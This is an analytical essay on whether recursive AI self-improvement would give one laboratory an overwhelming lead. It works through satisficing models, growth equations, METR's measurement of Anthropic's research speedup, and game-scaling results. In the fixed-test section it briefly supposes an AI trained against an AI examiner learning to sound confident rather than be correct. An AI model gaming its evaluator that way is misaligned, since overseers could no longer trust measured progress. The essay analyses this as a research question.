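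One problem with this evidence is that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Equal steps in rating therefore multiply the stronger player's relative score. This reply works less well for weather forecasts, which do not compete with one another on such a scale. Thorstad's observation may hold for how well a system understands the world but be a poor guide to how often it wins.

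Thorstad and Walsh both criticise the philosopher David Chalmers, who supposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers' example was Alan Turing. He thought Turing's design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and most people would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that design ability is so closely tied to intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have done what he did.

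Walsh draws a similar distinction between doing a task and improving one's ability to do it. When he wrote, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made every improvement to the learning methods. That part of his case is now dated, because METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI models were speeding up the development of their successors, though mostly as assistants to human researchers. Walsh's distinction still holds in a narrower form, because helping with many steps of research differs from choosing the right steps.

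### No large advantage, or a bounded one

These arguments could support the strong conclusion that self-improvement brings no large advantage, or the weaker one that the advantage has a limit, which depends on the contest.

The strong version needs demanding forms of premises 1, 2 and 4. Returns on thinking must start to shrink near the level rivals have already reached, in nearly every contest that matters. Self-improvement must be slow enough that rivals act before its benefits arrive. Small advantages must also not add up, because otherwise a competitor that wins slightly more often could use its gains to start the next round stronger. The strong version also depends on premise 3, because no laboratory study covers as many contests as evolution does. If animals are a poor guide to AI, there is little other evidence that shrinking returns are so widespread.

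Hanson's argument could also lead to the strong conclusion, without claiming that better decisions bring little benefit. If improvements spread to everyone quickly, all competitors gain and none gets far ahead. But an argument about satisficing cannot establish that improvements spread quickly, because that depends on leaks and copying.

The weak version requires much less, only that competitors have limited time and that something other than thinking, such as luck, a slow experiment or a shortage of materials, eventually limits the result of any given contest. It does not need premise 3 and is compatible with an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks and Simon's example of the well-fed animal both support the weak version.

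The weak version is hard to deny but less reassuring than critics may hope, because a limited advantage can still be large enough to overwhelm rivals. No amount of intelligence will win more than a third of rounds on average against an opponent who plays rock-paper-scissors at random, but a strong enough chess program wins almost every game against a person. War, trade and research lie somewhere between these two games, and the weak version doesn't specify where.

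## The view that satisficing is optimising under costs

One view is that satisficing can be a way of optimising, though critics of an overwhelming advantage often treat the two as opposites, as do many of the people they criticise. If further searching or thinking uses time or other resources, accepting the first good-enough option may be an agent's best policy. People and animals may then satisfice so often only because thinking uses a lot of their resources, so their behaviour does not show that optimisation fails. An AI that needs far fewer resources to think might do best with much higher standards.

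### Selling a car, one offer at a time

Ana is now selling an old car. Each buyer offers an amount between 0 and 1, in thousands of euros, with all amounts equally likely. Each offer costs her c in advertising and time, and she has to accept or refuse it before the next buyer arrives. How high should she set her aspiration level?

Suppose she has an offer of t. The next buyer will beat it with probability 1 − t, and by (1 − t)/2 on average when that happens. One more offer is therefore worth (1 − t)²/2 to her, and she should pay for it only if that is more than c. The two are equal when:

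t = 1 − √(2c)

Her best policy is to accept the first offer above this threshold, t. This is satisficing with an aspiration level she has calculated. Her expected payoff after paying for the search equals t, because accepting an offer of exactly t is as good as continuing to search.

| Cost per offer (c) | Threshold | Offers needed on average | Average sale price | Average cost of search | Net payoff |
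|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

If each offer costs 20 euros to get (c = 0.02), Ana accepts anything above 800 euros and meets five buyers on average. If she collected fifty offers and could still sell to the highest bidder, she would get about 980 euros for the car but spend 1,000 euros on the search.

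Now suppose an AI assistant can get her an offer for five cents (c = 0.00005). She can hold out for 990 euros, which takes a hundred offers on average. Cheaper search lets her set a higher standard, as people who expect an overwhelming advantage would predict. But the cost per offer has fallen 400-fold, while her payoff has risen only from 800 to 990 euros, about 24%. Even free search could add only another ten euros, because no buyer pays more than 1,000.

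### From the best action to the best program

Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, called this kind of rationality Type II. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, cites the distinction he drew in 1971. Type I rationality means choosing whatever has the highest expected utility, as if calculation took no time. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

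Russell and Subramanian use chess to show why type II rationality is hard to achieve. A program that always calculates the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A type II program would instead choose, for each move, the calculation that finds the best move it can within the time limit. But choosing that calculation also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

They therefore look for the best program instead of the best calculation. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that has the best expected results, out of all those its machine can run, in the situations the machine will face. Such a program always exists. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score against grandmasters under tournament rules, even if nobody knows which.

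In some simple cases, it is possible to prove which program is best. If each second of running time carries the same penalty, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest average score after subtracting its time penalty. Suppose a rule of thumb takes one second and scores 0.6 on average, while a thorough analysis takes ten seconds and scores 0.9. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, the rule of thumb is better, at 0.55 to 0.4, but if the penalty falls to 0.01, the analysis is better, at 0.8 to 0.59.

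Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as making the best possible use of the mind's limited resources when reasoning and deciding, and calls this resource rationality. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) say that the best heuristic for a situation is the one with the highest expected value of the result minus the expected cost of the thinking. That cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

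Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems where information is costly.

### Calculating how much to calculate

Ana's formula works only if she knows how the offers are spread and what each one costs. If finding this out costs 400 euros in market research, she is left with 400 euros on average, less than the 480 she would have if she accepted the first offer. To decide whether the research is worthwhile, she would have to estimate its benefits. That estimate also takes effort, so she would have to decide whether it is worthwhile too, and so on without end.

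The psychologist Peter Todd makes this regress objection in *Simple Inference Heuristics versus Complex Decision Machines* (1999). He writes that "optimization under constraints can require even more knowledge and computation than unbounded rationality", because an agent would have to work out the costs and benefits of searching, or not searching, for each further piece of information.

Todd prefers stopping rules that involve no such calculation. For example, an agent can look at a few options and then accept the first one better than the best of those. This rule would ruin Ana, because if offers never run out, the expected wait for one that beats the best so far is infinite. But if she lets four offers go and then accepts the first one better than the *second* best of those four, she makes 640 euros on average at 20 euros per offer, without knowing anything about the market.

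If the cost of each offer falls to five cents, this rule still makes her only about 800 euros, while the calculated threshold would make her 990. To benefit fully from the lower cost, she would have to look at many more than four offers before setting her standard, so somebody has to take the cost into account when choosing that number.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good rules for most of our decisions, so people only need to follow these rules rather than work them out themselves. Russell and Subramanian's approach is similar, since a designer can look for a good program once and the machine can then use it many times.

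They also show that the designer does not need to know the time pressure exactly. They describe a program that runs a series of procedures, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the previous one's. If each procedure is the best for its deadline, the program needs a machine only about four times as fast to match a program designed for the actual time pressure. If the value of a result falls at a constant rate over time, the program also needs a rule for when to stop, so they give it an aspiration level.

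Ana's case suggests that a rough calculation is often enough. If each offer costs her 20 euros, any threshold between 600 and 900 euros earns her at least 750 euros on average, compared with a maximum of 800 for the best threshold. She mainly has to avoid extremes. If she insists on 960 euros, she averages 480, the same as if she accepted the first offer.

These replies are convincing for recurring decisions but weaker for new ones. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that their method is hard to apply while people are still adapting to a new environment. A laboratory deciding how to use a three-month lead over its rivals may face that decision only once. An AI that redesigns itself also cannot leave the whole calculation to an earlier designer. At some point it has to rely on a method of improvement that it has not compared with the alternatives. It can still improve, but we cannot assume that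 it divides its time optimally between improving itself and acting.

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, criticise both camps. They argue that the cost of further search may be impossible to determine, and that a satisficer cannot set a sensible aspiration level without first exploring what is attainable, although satisficing was meant to avoid that exploration. They propose calling an option good enough if its benefits at least cover its costs, and if no other option has greater benefits without higher costs, or lower costs without smaller benefits. The first condition is very lenient, since Ana could accept 100 euros for her car if the offer cost her 20. The second requires her to search again, because she must compare the offer with others.

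### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

A different objection is that one can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable costs. If Ana accepts the first offer above 500 euros, a defender can say that each offer must cost her 125 euros in time and worry. If she holds out for 900, the defender can say that each offer costs her five euros. Every threshold between 500 and 1,000 euros is optimal for some cost per offer.

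Bates, Sims and Jacobs raise this problem in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article. They complain that researchers assume a shortage of time to explain decisions, a shortage of memory to explain remembering, and something else to explain language. They warn that this may lead to "just-so" theorizing if nothing limits what counts as a constraint. They would rather explain all these cases by a single constraint, the amount of information a mind can store or transmit.

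Lieder and Griffiths answer that a lack of time differs from a lack of memory, and that researchers should measure the constraints independently or test them afterwards. Researchers can then find that someone is not resource-rational. For example, if measurements show that each offer costs Ana 20 euros and she accepts the first above 500, she makes 710 euros on average when she could have made 800.

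At least one real example comes from experiments in which people watch moving dots and judge whether more of them are going left or right, earning the most by being both quick and accurate. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more information before answering than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. This counts in favour of the theory as science, because the theory made a prediction that could fail. It also shows that people do not always satisfice at the right level.

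But Lieder and Griffiths admit that mental costs are hard to measure, which makes their models difficult to refute in practice. They say their assumption that people use their resources optimally is meant to generate hypotheses, not to prove that people are rational. They also point out that if many rules perform almost equally well, evolution and learning need not settle on the best one.

The third position therefore shows only that a good-enough rule *can* be the best policy, not that any particular animal's rule is. Anyone who dismisses the evidence from evolution because thinking takes animals too much time and energy should have some estimate of how much it takes.

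### What cheaper thinking is worth

If the best aspiration level depends on the cost of thinking, it is more useful to ask how much an agent gains when that cost falls than whether optimisers beat satisficers. Ana gained 24%, but the gain can be very different in other searches.

Her gain was small because no offer exceeds 1,000 euros. Suppose instead that she is looking for inventions, and that their value has no upper limit. The chance of finding one worth at least x is 1/x², so one in a hundred is worth at least 10. If she has already found one worth t, another look is worth 1/t to her on average, so her best threshold is 1/c. Her expected payoff again equals the threshold. When the cost of a look falls 400-fold, from 0.02 to 0.00005, her payoff also rises 400-fold, from 50 to 20,000. At the lower cost, however, she needs 400 million looks on average, and her rivals may not give her the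 time.

Cheaper thinking may also leave much of the cost unchanged. Suppose Ana spends 20 euros on each offer for her car, 15 on thinking and five on the buyer's test drive. If thinking becomes free, an offer still costs five euros, and her payoff rises to 900 euros instead of 990. In some tasks a simple rule does better even when thinking is free, so making thinking cheaper has no benefit.

On the other hand, a small gain in payoff can decide a contest. Suppose two firms are searching for a product design among designs whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers buy only the better product. One firm pays 0.02 to examine each design and accepts the first above 0.8. The other pays 0.00005 and accepts the first above 0.99. The second firm has the better design 97.5% of the time, although its payoff from the search alone would be only 24% higher. The first firm could respond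 by raising its standard, but it would have to pay much more for every improvement.

The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, which also uses up resources before an agent acts. If Ana has a thousand cars to sell, cutting the cost of an offer from 20 euros to five cents is worth up to 190,000 euros to her. All further reductions together are worth at most 10,000 euros, so she should soon stop improving her search and start selling. But if she is looking for inventions whose value has no limit, every halving of the cost doubles her expected payoff, and she has a much better reason to keep improving her search.

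## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Ana has good reason to keep improving her search for inventions as long as each halving of her costs takes no more effort than the last. An AI laboratory may find that each improvement takes more effort. Its newest system may be a better researcher than the previous one, but the remaining problems are harder because the laboratory has already solved the easy ones. Self-improvement speeds up if the gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

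### The growth equation

Economists often describe this balance with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of an AI system, and dA/dt is how fast that capability grows. The constant k sets the general pace and is unrelated to the k of the nuclear pile. The returns exponent, r, determines how the pace changes as capability rises. At r = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes longer than the one before if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

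Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The next three then take this many months:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 87 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 31 |

At r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 41 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity because A goes to infinity at a definite date. Researchers who use the equation generally expect it to stop matching reality before then, just as exponential growth stops describing bacteria once their food runs out.

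Growth continues at every value of r. Even at r = 0.5, capability eventually grows with the square of time. Walsh's series never reaches 2, so it has a ceiling, which is a stronger limit than the shrinking returns in this equation.

### Extra researchers and harder problems

The value of r depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how researchers produce new technology, and the philosopher Toby Ord uses it to derive r in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Jones's central equation is:

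dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for teams making the same discovery or getting in each other's way. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 62%. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.5, if the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 29%.

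With a fixed staff, r is 1 − β, so progress slows. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a growing population, which was partly the result of better technology.

A laboratory whose AI can do research as well as people has another way to add researchers. Let A now measure how much research the AI does with a given amount of computing power, C. The laboratory then has the equivalent of C × A researchers, and Jones's equation becomes:

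dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the laboratory's computing power stays the same, r = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up when λ is larger than β, because the gain from extra researchers then outweighs the slowdown from harder problems. At λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer.

Some other papers use r for λ/β, which also has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate but is a different number. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, it is 1.4. Putting 1.4 into the growth equation would make each doubling appear to take 24% less time than the one before, when the correct figure is 13%.

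Ord points out that this is really a model of a labour explosion, because A measures efficiency. The laboratory gets more and more researchers, but they are no cleverer than before. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

The model is also too optimistic because it uses all the computing power to run researchers, who need some of it to test their ideas. If the AI becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory may have twice as many researchers waiting for the same machines.

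### Generation time

The growth equation also assumes that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, a new system contributes nothing until someone has finished building it and put it to work. Ord therefore models self-improvement as a series of steps, each lasting one generation time.

Suppose capability A starts at 2 and each generation adds A². The continuous equation with r = 2 would reach infinity after half a generation. In discrete steps, capability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite after any finite number of generations.

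Ord proves that a singularity requires capability to rise without limit over the generations, and generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. He takes an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers might double the speed of computers and thereby their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and the singularity comes after four years. But if the generations last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is never a singularity.

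Two of Ord's examples show that this result hardly depends on how much each generation adds to A. In one, each generation multiplies A by 2^A and the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but there is no singularity. In the other, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, but there is a singularity because the generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

This distinction can mislead in a contest between laboratories, because the loop without a singularity may be the greater concern for rivals. If the first generation takes a year and A starts at 1, the loop without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number in a little over two years. By then, the loop with a singularity has reached about 3, and its singularity is a century away.

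Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as developing the next kind of chip-making machine, while others take months, such as finding a better way to train a model. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software and tools around the model, within seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same.

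If each generation takes at least some minimum time, growth can still outpace every exponential, but it can't reach infinity in finite time. It keeps outpacing exponentials only if each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last. If the percentage stays constant, growth settles into an exponential at machine speed. Ord thinks it plausible that capability will grow at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the time between generations, continue for a while at a fast but constant rate, and finally level off.

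A minimum time per generation also limits how many generations a leader can get ahead of a rival. If each generation takes six months, a laboratory that runs the same loop three months later is never more than one generation behind. This would protect rivals if each generation brought a 20% gain, but not if it brought the jump from 42 to 1,806.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides evidence from a real self-improvement loop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but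 did not pay it.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

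The result depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses by METR gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A result of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to standard tests less than other developers do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

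The evidence for acceleration also depends heavily on models the public has never seen. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and the old pace of progress otherwise. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models.

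In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) complains that Anthropic's redactions left the public with the conclusion but not the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to read it. thezvi therefore goes too far in taking METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. The redactions are a reason to be more uncertain in both directions.

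METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is therefore unclear how much Anthropic's research would slow down without AI. As a rough estimate, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has added 0.72 and the pace would otherwise be 1.18. Anthropic would then be working about 1.6 times as fast as it would without the added help.

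### Self-reports and company estimates

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than this. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that figure.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a fourfold gain, on a natural reading, would mean Anthropic was as happy with its AI as it would be with no AI and technical staff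 who got four hours of work done in every hour, meetings included. The essay considers this very unlikely.

Even if these polls were accurate, they would not necessarily support an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI gives Anthropic the equivalent of 12 times as many researchers, but the company moves only 1.6 times as fast. In Jones's equation, λ would then be about 0.19 (12^0.19 ≈ 1.6), which means that extra researchers help very little. Progress would accelerate only if new ideas became harder to find at a very slow rate. This calculation could be too pessimistic, since the latest productivity gains may not have affected finished models yet, but it is more likely that the employees are overestimating how much AI helps them.

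Anthropic's own published estimates were lower than METR's. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa writes that its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. According to thezvi, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a speedup of at least 1.5.

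These figures could both be right. Anthropic's statement in August compared its research with the same research done without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 measures recent progress against earlier progress. On the rough calculation above, 1.9 in METR's sense corresponds to about 1.6 in Anthropic's.

METR still thinks that Anthropic told the public too little. It said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Anthropic's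 co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, as quoted by ETV Bharat.

### From a faster pace to a value of r

Suppose Anthropic's pace really has almost doubled. To calculate r, we would also need to know how much more capable its models became over the same period. If equal steps on the index represent equal percentage gains in capability, a tenfold rise in capability would give an r of about 1.28. A hundredfold rise would give 1.14, because it would have taken more improvement to produce the same acceleration. We cannot tell from the index which is right, because its points do not translate into multiples of capability.

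These values also assume that only capability changed, but a laboratory's supply of chips usually grows too. METR ruled out an *acceleration* in the growth of training compute as the cause, though compute could still have grown quickly the whole time. Growth in compute can hide a weak loop. For example, if λ = 0.7 and β = 0.9, then r is 0.8 and progress would slow down on a fixed set of chips. If the laboratory instead doubles its computing power every year, its AI's efficiency eventually settles into doubling three and a half times a year. Outsiders would see rapid, steady progress, but it would slow down as soon as the laboratory stopped buying chips.

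A doubling of the pace of research may also be a one-time increase if AI has taken over the routine half of the work and a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes slows the rest.

Ord argues more generally that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth towards infinity, because the outcome depends on what happens at levels of capability that nobody has reached. An r above 1 is only weak evidence for such growth. He gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on. This looks explosive but never leads to a singularity. But it would multiply capability about 310 times in the first year, so rivals could fall far behind even without a singularity.

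Ord suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times. METR's findings offer a hint about Anthropic's. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. But a laboratory can train several models at once, and a model finished in September may have contributed nothing to the one finished in October. Measuring the generation time would require finding out how long it takes before a new model does useful work on a successor.

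The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks the loop is far too weak for an explosion. In September he estimated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relies on a mathematical model of the loop and on the available measurements, including data from OpenAI. He also argues that:

- real research is harder than the tests on which AI does well, and impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns;
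- laboratories need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace;
- better AI may be necessary just to maintain that pace, because ideas get harder to find.

If the strength of the loop works like Yudkowsky's k, it is between 0.1 and 0.2 by Naam's estimate, while METR's figures suggest almost 0.4. In the rough calculation above, AI contributes 0.72 of a total pace of 1.9, so nearly 40% of Anthropic's progress comes from AI that earlier progress made possible. The METR-based k would need to be more than two and a half times as large to reach 1. The conversion to k is crude, since it ignores delays and assumes METR's guess of 80% is right.

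Naam also wrote, more than five weeks before METR's assessment appeared, that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. The assessment weakens that claim more than it weakens his argument about resources, because METR measured how fast Anthropic improves its models, not how fast it would improve them without a growing supply of chips. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the debate needs better data.

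Others have drawn much more dramatic conclusions from the same trends. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading research by mid-2027 and perhaps near-full automation by the end of that year. Even if these dates are right, progress might not keep accelerating afterwards, because a laboratory without any human researchers could still have an r of 0.8.

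METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. A year without serious bottlenecks would be compatible with either side's view of the longer run.

METR's figures therefore make it hard to argue that AI does little to speed up AI research, but they do not show that r is above 1. The lower estimates are consistent with a much weaker feedback loop.

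### Improving against a fixed test

To tell which changes make its AI better, a laboratory often uses a test and keeps the changes that raise the score. If a system already solves 60 of the test's 100 problems, its future gains can total at most 40 problems, so they must eventually shrink to nothing. Once it solves all 100, the laboratory can no longer use the test to tell a change that makes the system more capable from one that has no effect.

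Progress can stall earlier if the test is crude, because a system can learn from a fixed test only what the test can distinguish. This is called the evaluator limit. For example, a test that only checks whether a program gives the right output scores clear and muddled programs the same, so training against it doesn't teach a system the difference.

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove that if every round brings some improvement, gains on any score with a fixed maximum must shrink towards zero. They add that an AI agent can escape this only if the set of changes it can make keeps growing. An agent that cannot retrain its model might still expand that set for a while by rewriting its scaffold. For example, it could write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it to check repairs it couldn't check before. They assume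 that the unchanged model eventually limits how far the agent can improve.

Their proof is simple, and they admit that its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether quality has a fixed maximum. A test score can't exceed 100%, but there may be no best possible computer program, or none that anyone will reach soon. The proof therefore shows that improvement on a single test must level off, but it doesn't show the same for ability itself.

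Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also tested the loop in practice. They gave an AI agent four rounds to repair each of 55 faults from real software projects, using either a stronger or a weaker model and one of three kinds of feedback on its previous attempt. They ran every combination five times, for 1,650 runs in total. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero, but the remaining faults were also fewer and harder. In 401 programming sessions, the amount of code that changed also fell steadily over time. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the pattern may have nothing to do with the limits of AI. The researchers say they cannot tell the cause from their data.

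The results on groups of agents are more informative, because they bear on the worry that copies of one system share blind spots. The 30 agents, all built on models from a single company, often failed at the same tasks. At least one of the 55 tasks was too hard for all of them, and on 23 tasks a majority failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. Choosing the best agent's answer does better than voting, but no better than that agent could do alone. However, the agents were very similar, and a more varied group might do better.

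The evaluator limit also affects the measurement of progress. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests of AI research had begun to saturate, which means they no longer registered all the gains in its models' abilities. Saturated tests can make progress seem slower than it is. By contrast, METR cautions that its index may exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, Infobae reports.

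Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems where a computer can check the answer, and Ord also worries that performance may level off where no such check exists. An AI might then become extremely efficient at mathematics and programming without getting much better at judging which research project is worth a year's work. Laboratories need that judgement too, so it could limit the rest of the self-improvement loop.

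The obvious remedy is to make the test harder as the system improves. This happens automatically when a chess program plays against its own latest version, because the opponent improves too. The rules still determine who has won, however good the players become. For other tasks, a laboratory could have one AI set problems for another and mark the answers, but nothing would guarantee that the marks are right. If the examiner gives confident answers higher marks than correct ones, the other system will learn to sound confident, and both may appear to improve for many rounds.

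Someone therefore has to check the examiner against something outside the loop, such as an experiment, an expert's judgement or customers' experience. AI can speed up some of these checks. But if a new research strategy takes six months to show results, a laboratory will often have to wait that long to learn whether its AI has become better at choosing strategies, even if the AI can produce a new version of itself every day.

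## How much better decisions improve the odds of winning

A laboratory may establish that its newest AI chooses better strategies than the last one, but how much more often it will beat its rivals depends on the contest. Board games are a good place to start because the rules define who has won and computers can play millions of games.

### From a rating lead to a share of the points

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected share of the points is:

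E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point.

| Rating lead | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Increasing the lead from 0 to 100 points raises the share by 14 percentage points, while increasing it from 400 to 800 adds only eight.

What extra strength is worth therefore depends on the opponent. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives a strong club player a rating of about 1800, Magnus Carlsen's record as 2882, and the best programs more than 3600. By the formula, Carlsen should take 99.8% of the points from the club player, so someone who only has to beat club players gains almost nothing by replacing Carlsen with a program. Against an opponent as good as Carlsen, the same replacement raises the expected share from 50% to about 98%. (Programs rarely play people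 now, so their ratings may not be exactly comparable.)

### Many rounds, or one

A modest advantage grows if the players meet often. Suppose there are no draws and the stronger player has a 64% chance of winning each round. That player would win a best-of-101 match about 99.8% of the time.

The size of each bet also matters. Suppose a leader has 10 chips, its rivals together have 70, and the leader has a 64% chance of winning each bet. If they bet one chip at a time until one side runs out, the leader has a 99.7% chance of winning all the chips, despite starting with an eighth of them. If the leader has to bet all its chips every time, it needs three wins in a row, and its chance falls to 26%.

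Repeated contests work against the leader when a single defeat is fatal. A leader that must beat ten rivals one after another, with a 64% chance against each, succeeds about 1% of the time. With a 99% chance against each, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A small edge may produce an overwhelming advantage if the leader can survive losing some contests, but otherwise the leader must be nearly certain to win each one.

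### What extra computing power buys

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how strength grows with computing power in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had them play each other roughly 700 million times. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two games in three.

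Each doubling adds about 150 points and multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.4, however many doublings came before. But the share of wins against a fixed opponent levels off as it approaches 100%. If the program and its opponent start as equals, four successive doublings raise the program's share of wins from 50% to about 70%, 85%, 93% and 97%.

Jones compares this to a game of chance in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Jones warns that the resemblance may be a coincidence. If it isn't, stronger players win mostly because they have looked through more options.

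These are old results from small programs, and they don't tell us how much a doubling would help an AI system of 2026. But other games show a similar pattern to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. The survey of chess and Go that Thorstad cites also fits the pattern.

A player's odds of winning stop improving once it plays perfectly. On the 9×9 board, Jones's programs reached that level in just under three hours on a single graphics card, and any rival with the same card could have done the same. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a leader can stay ahead for longer in a more complicated game.

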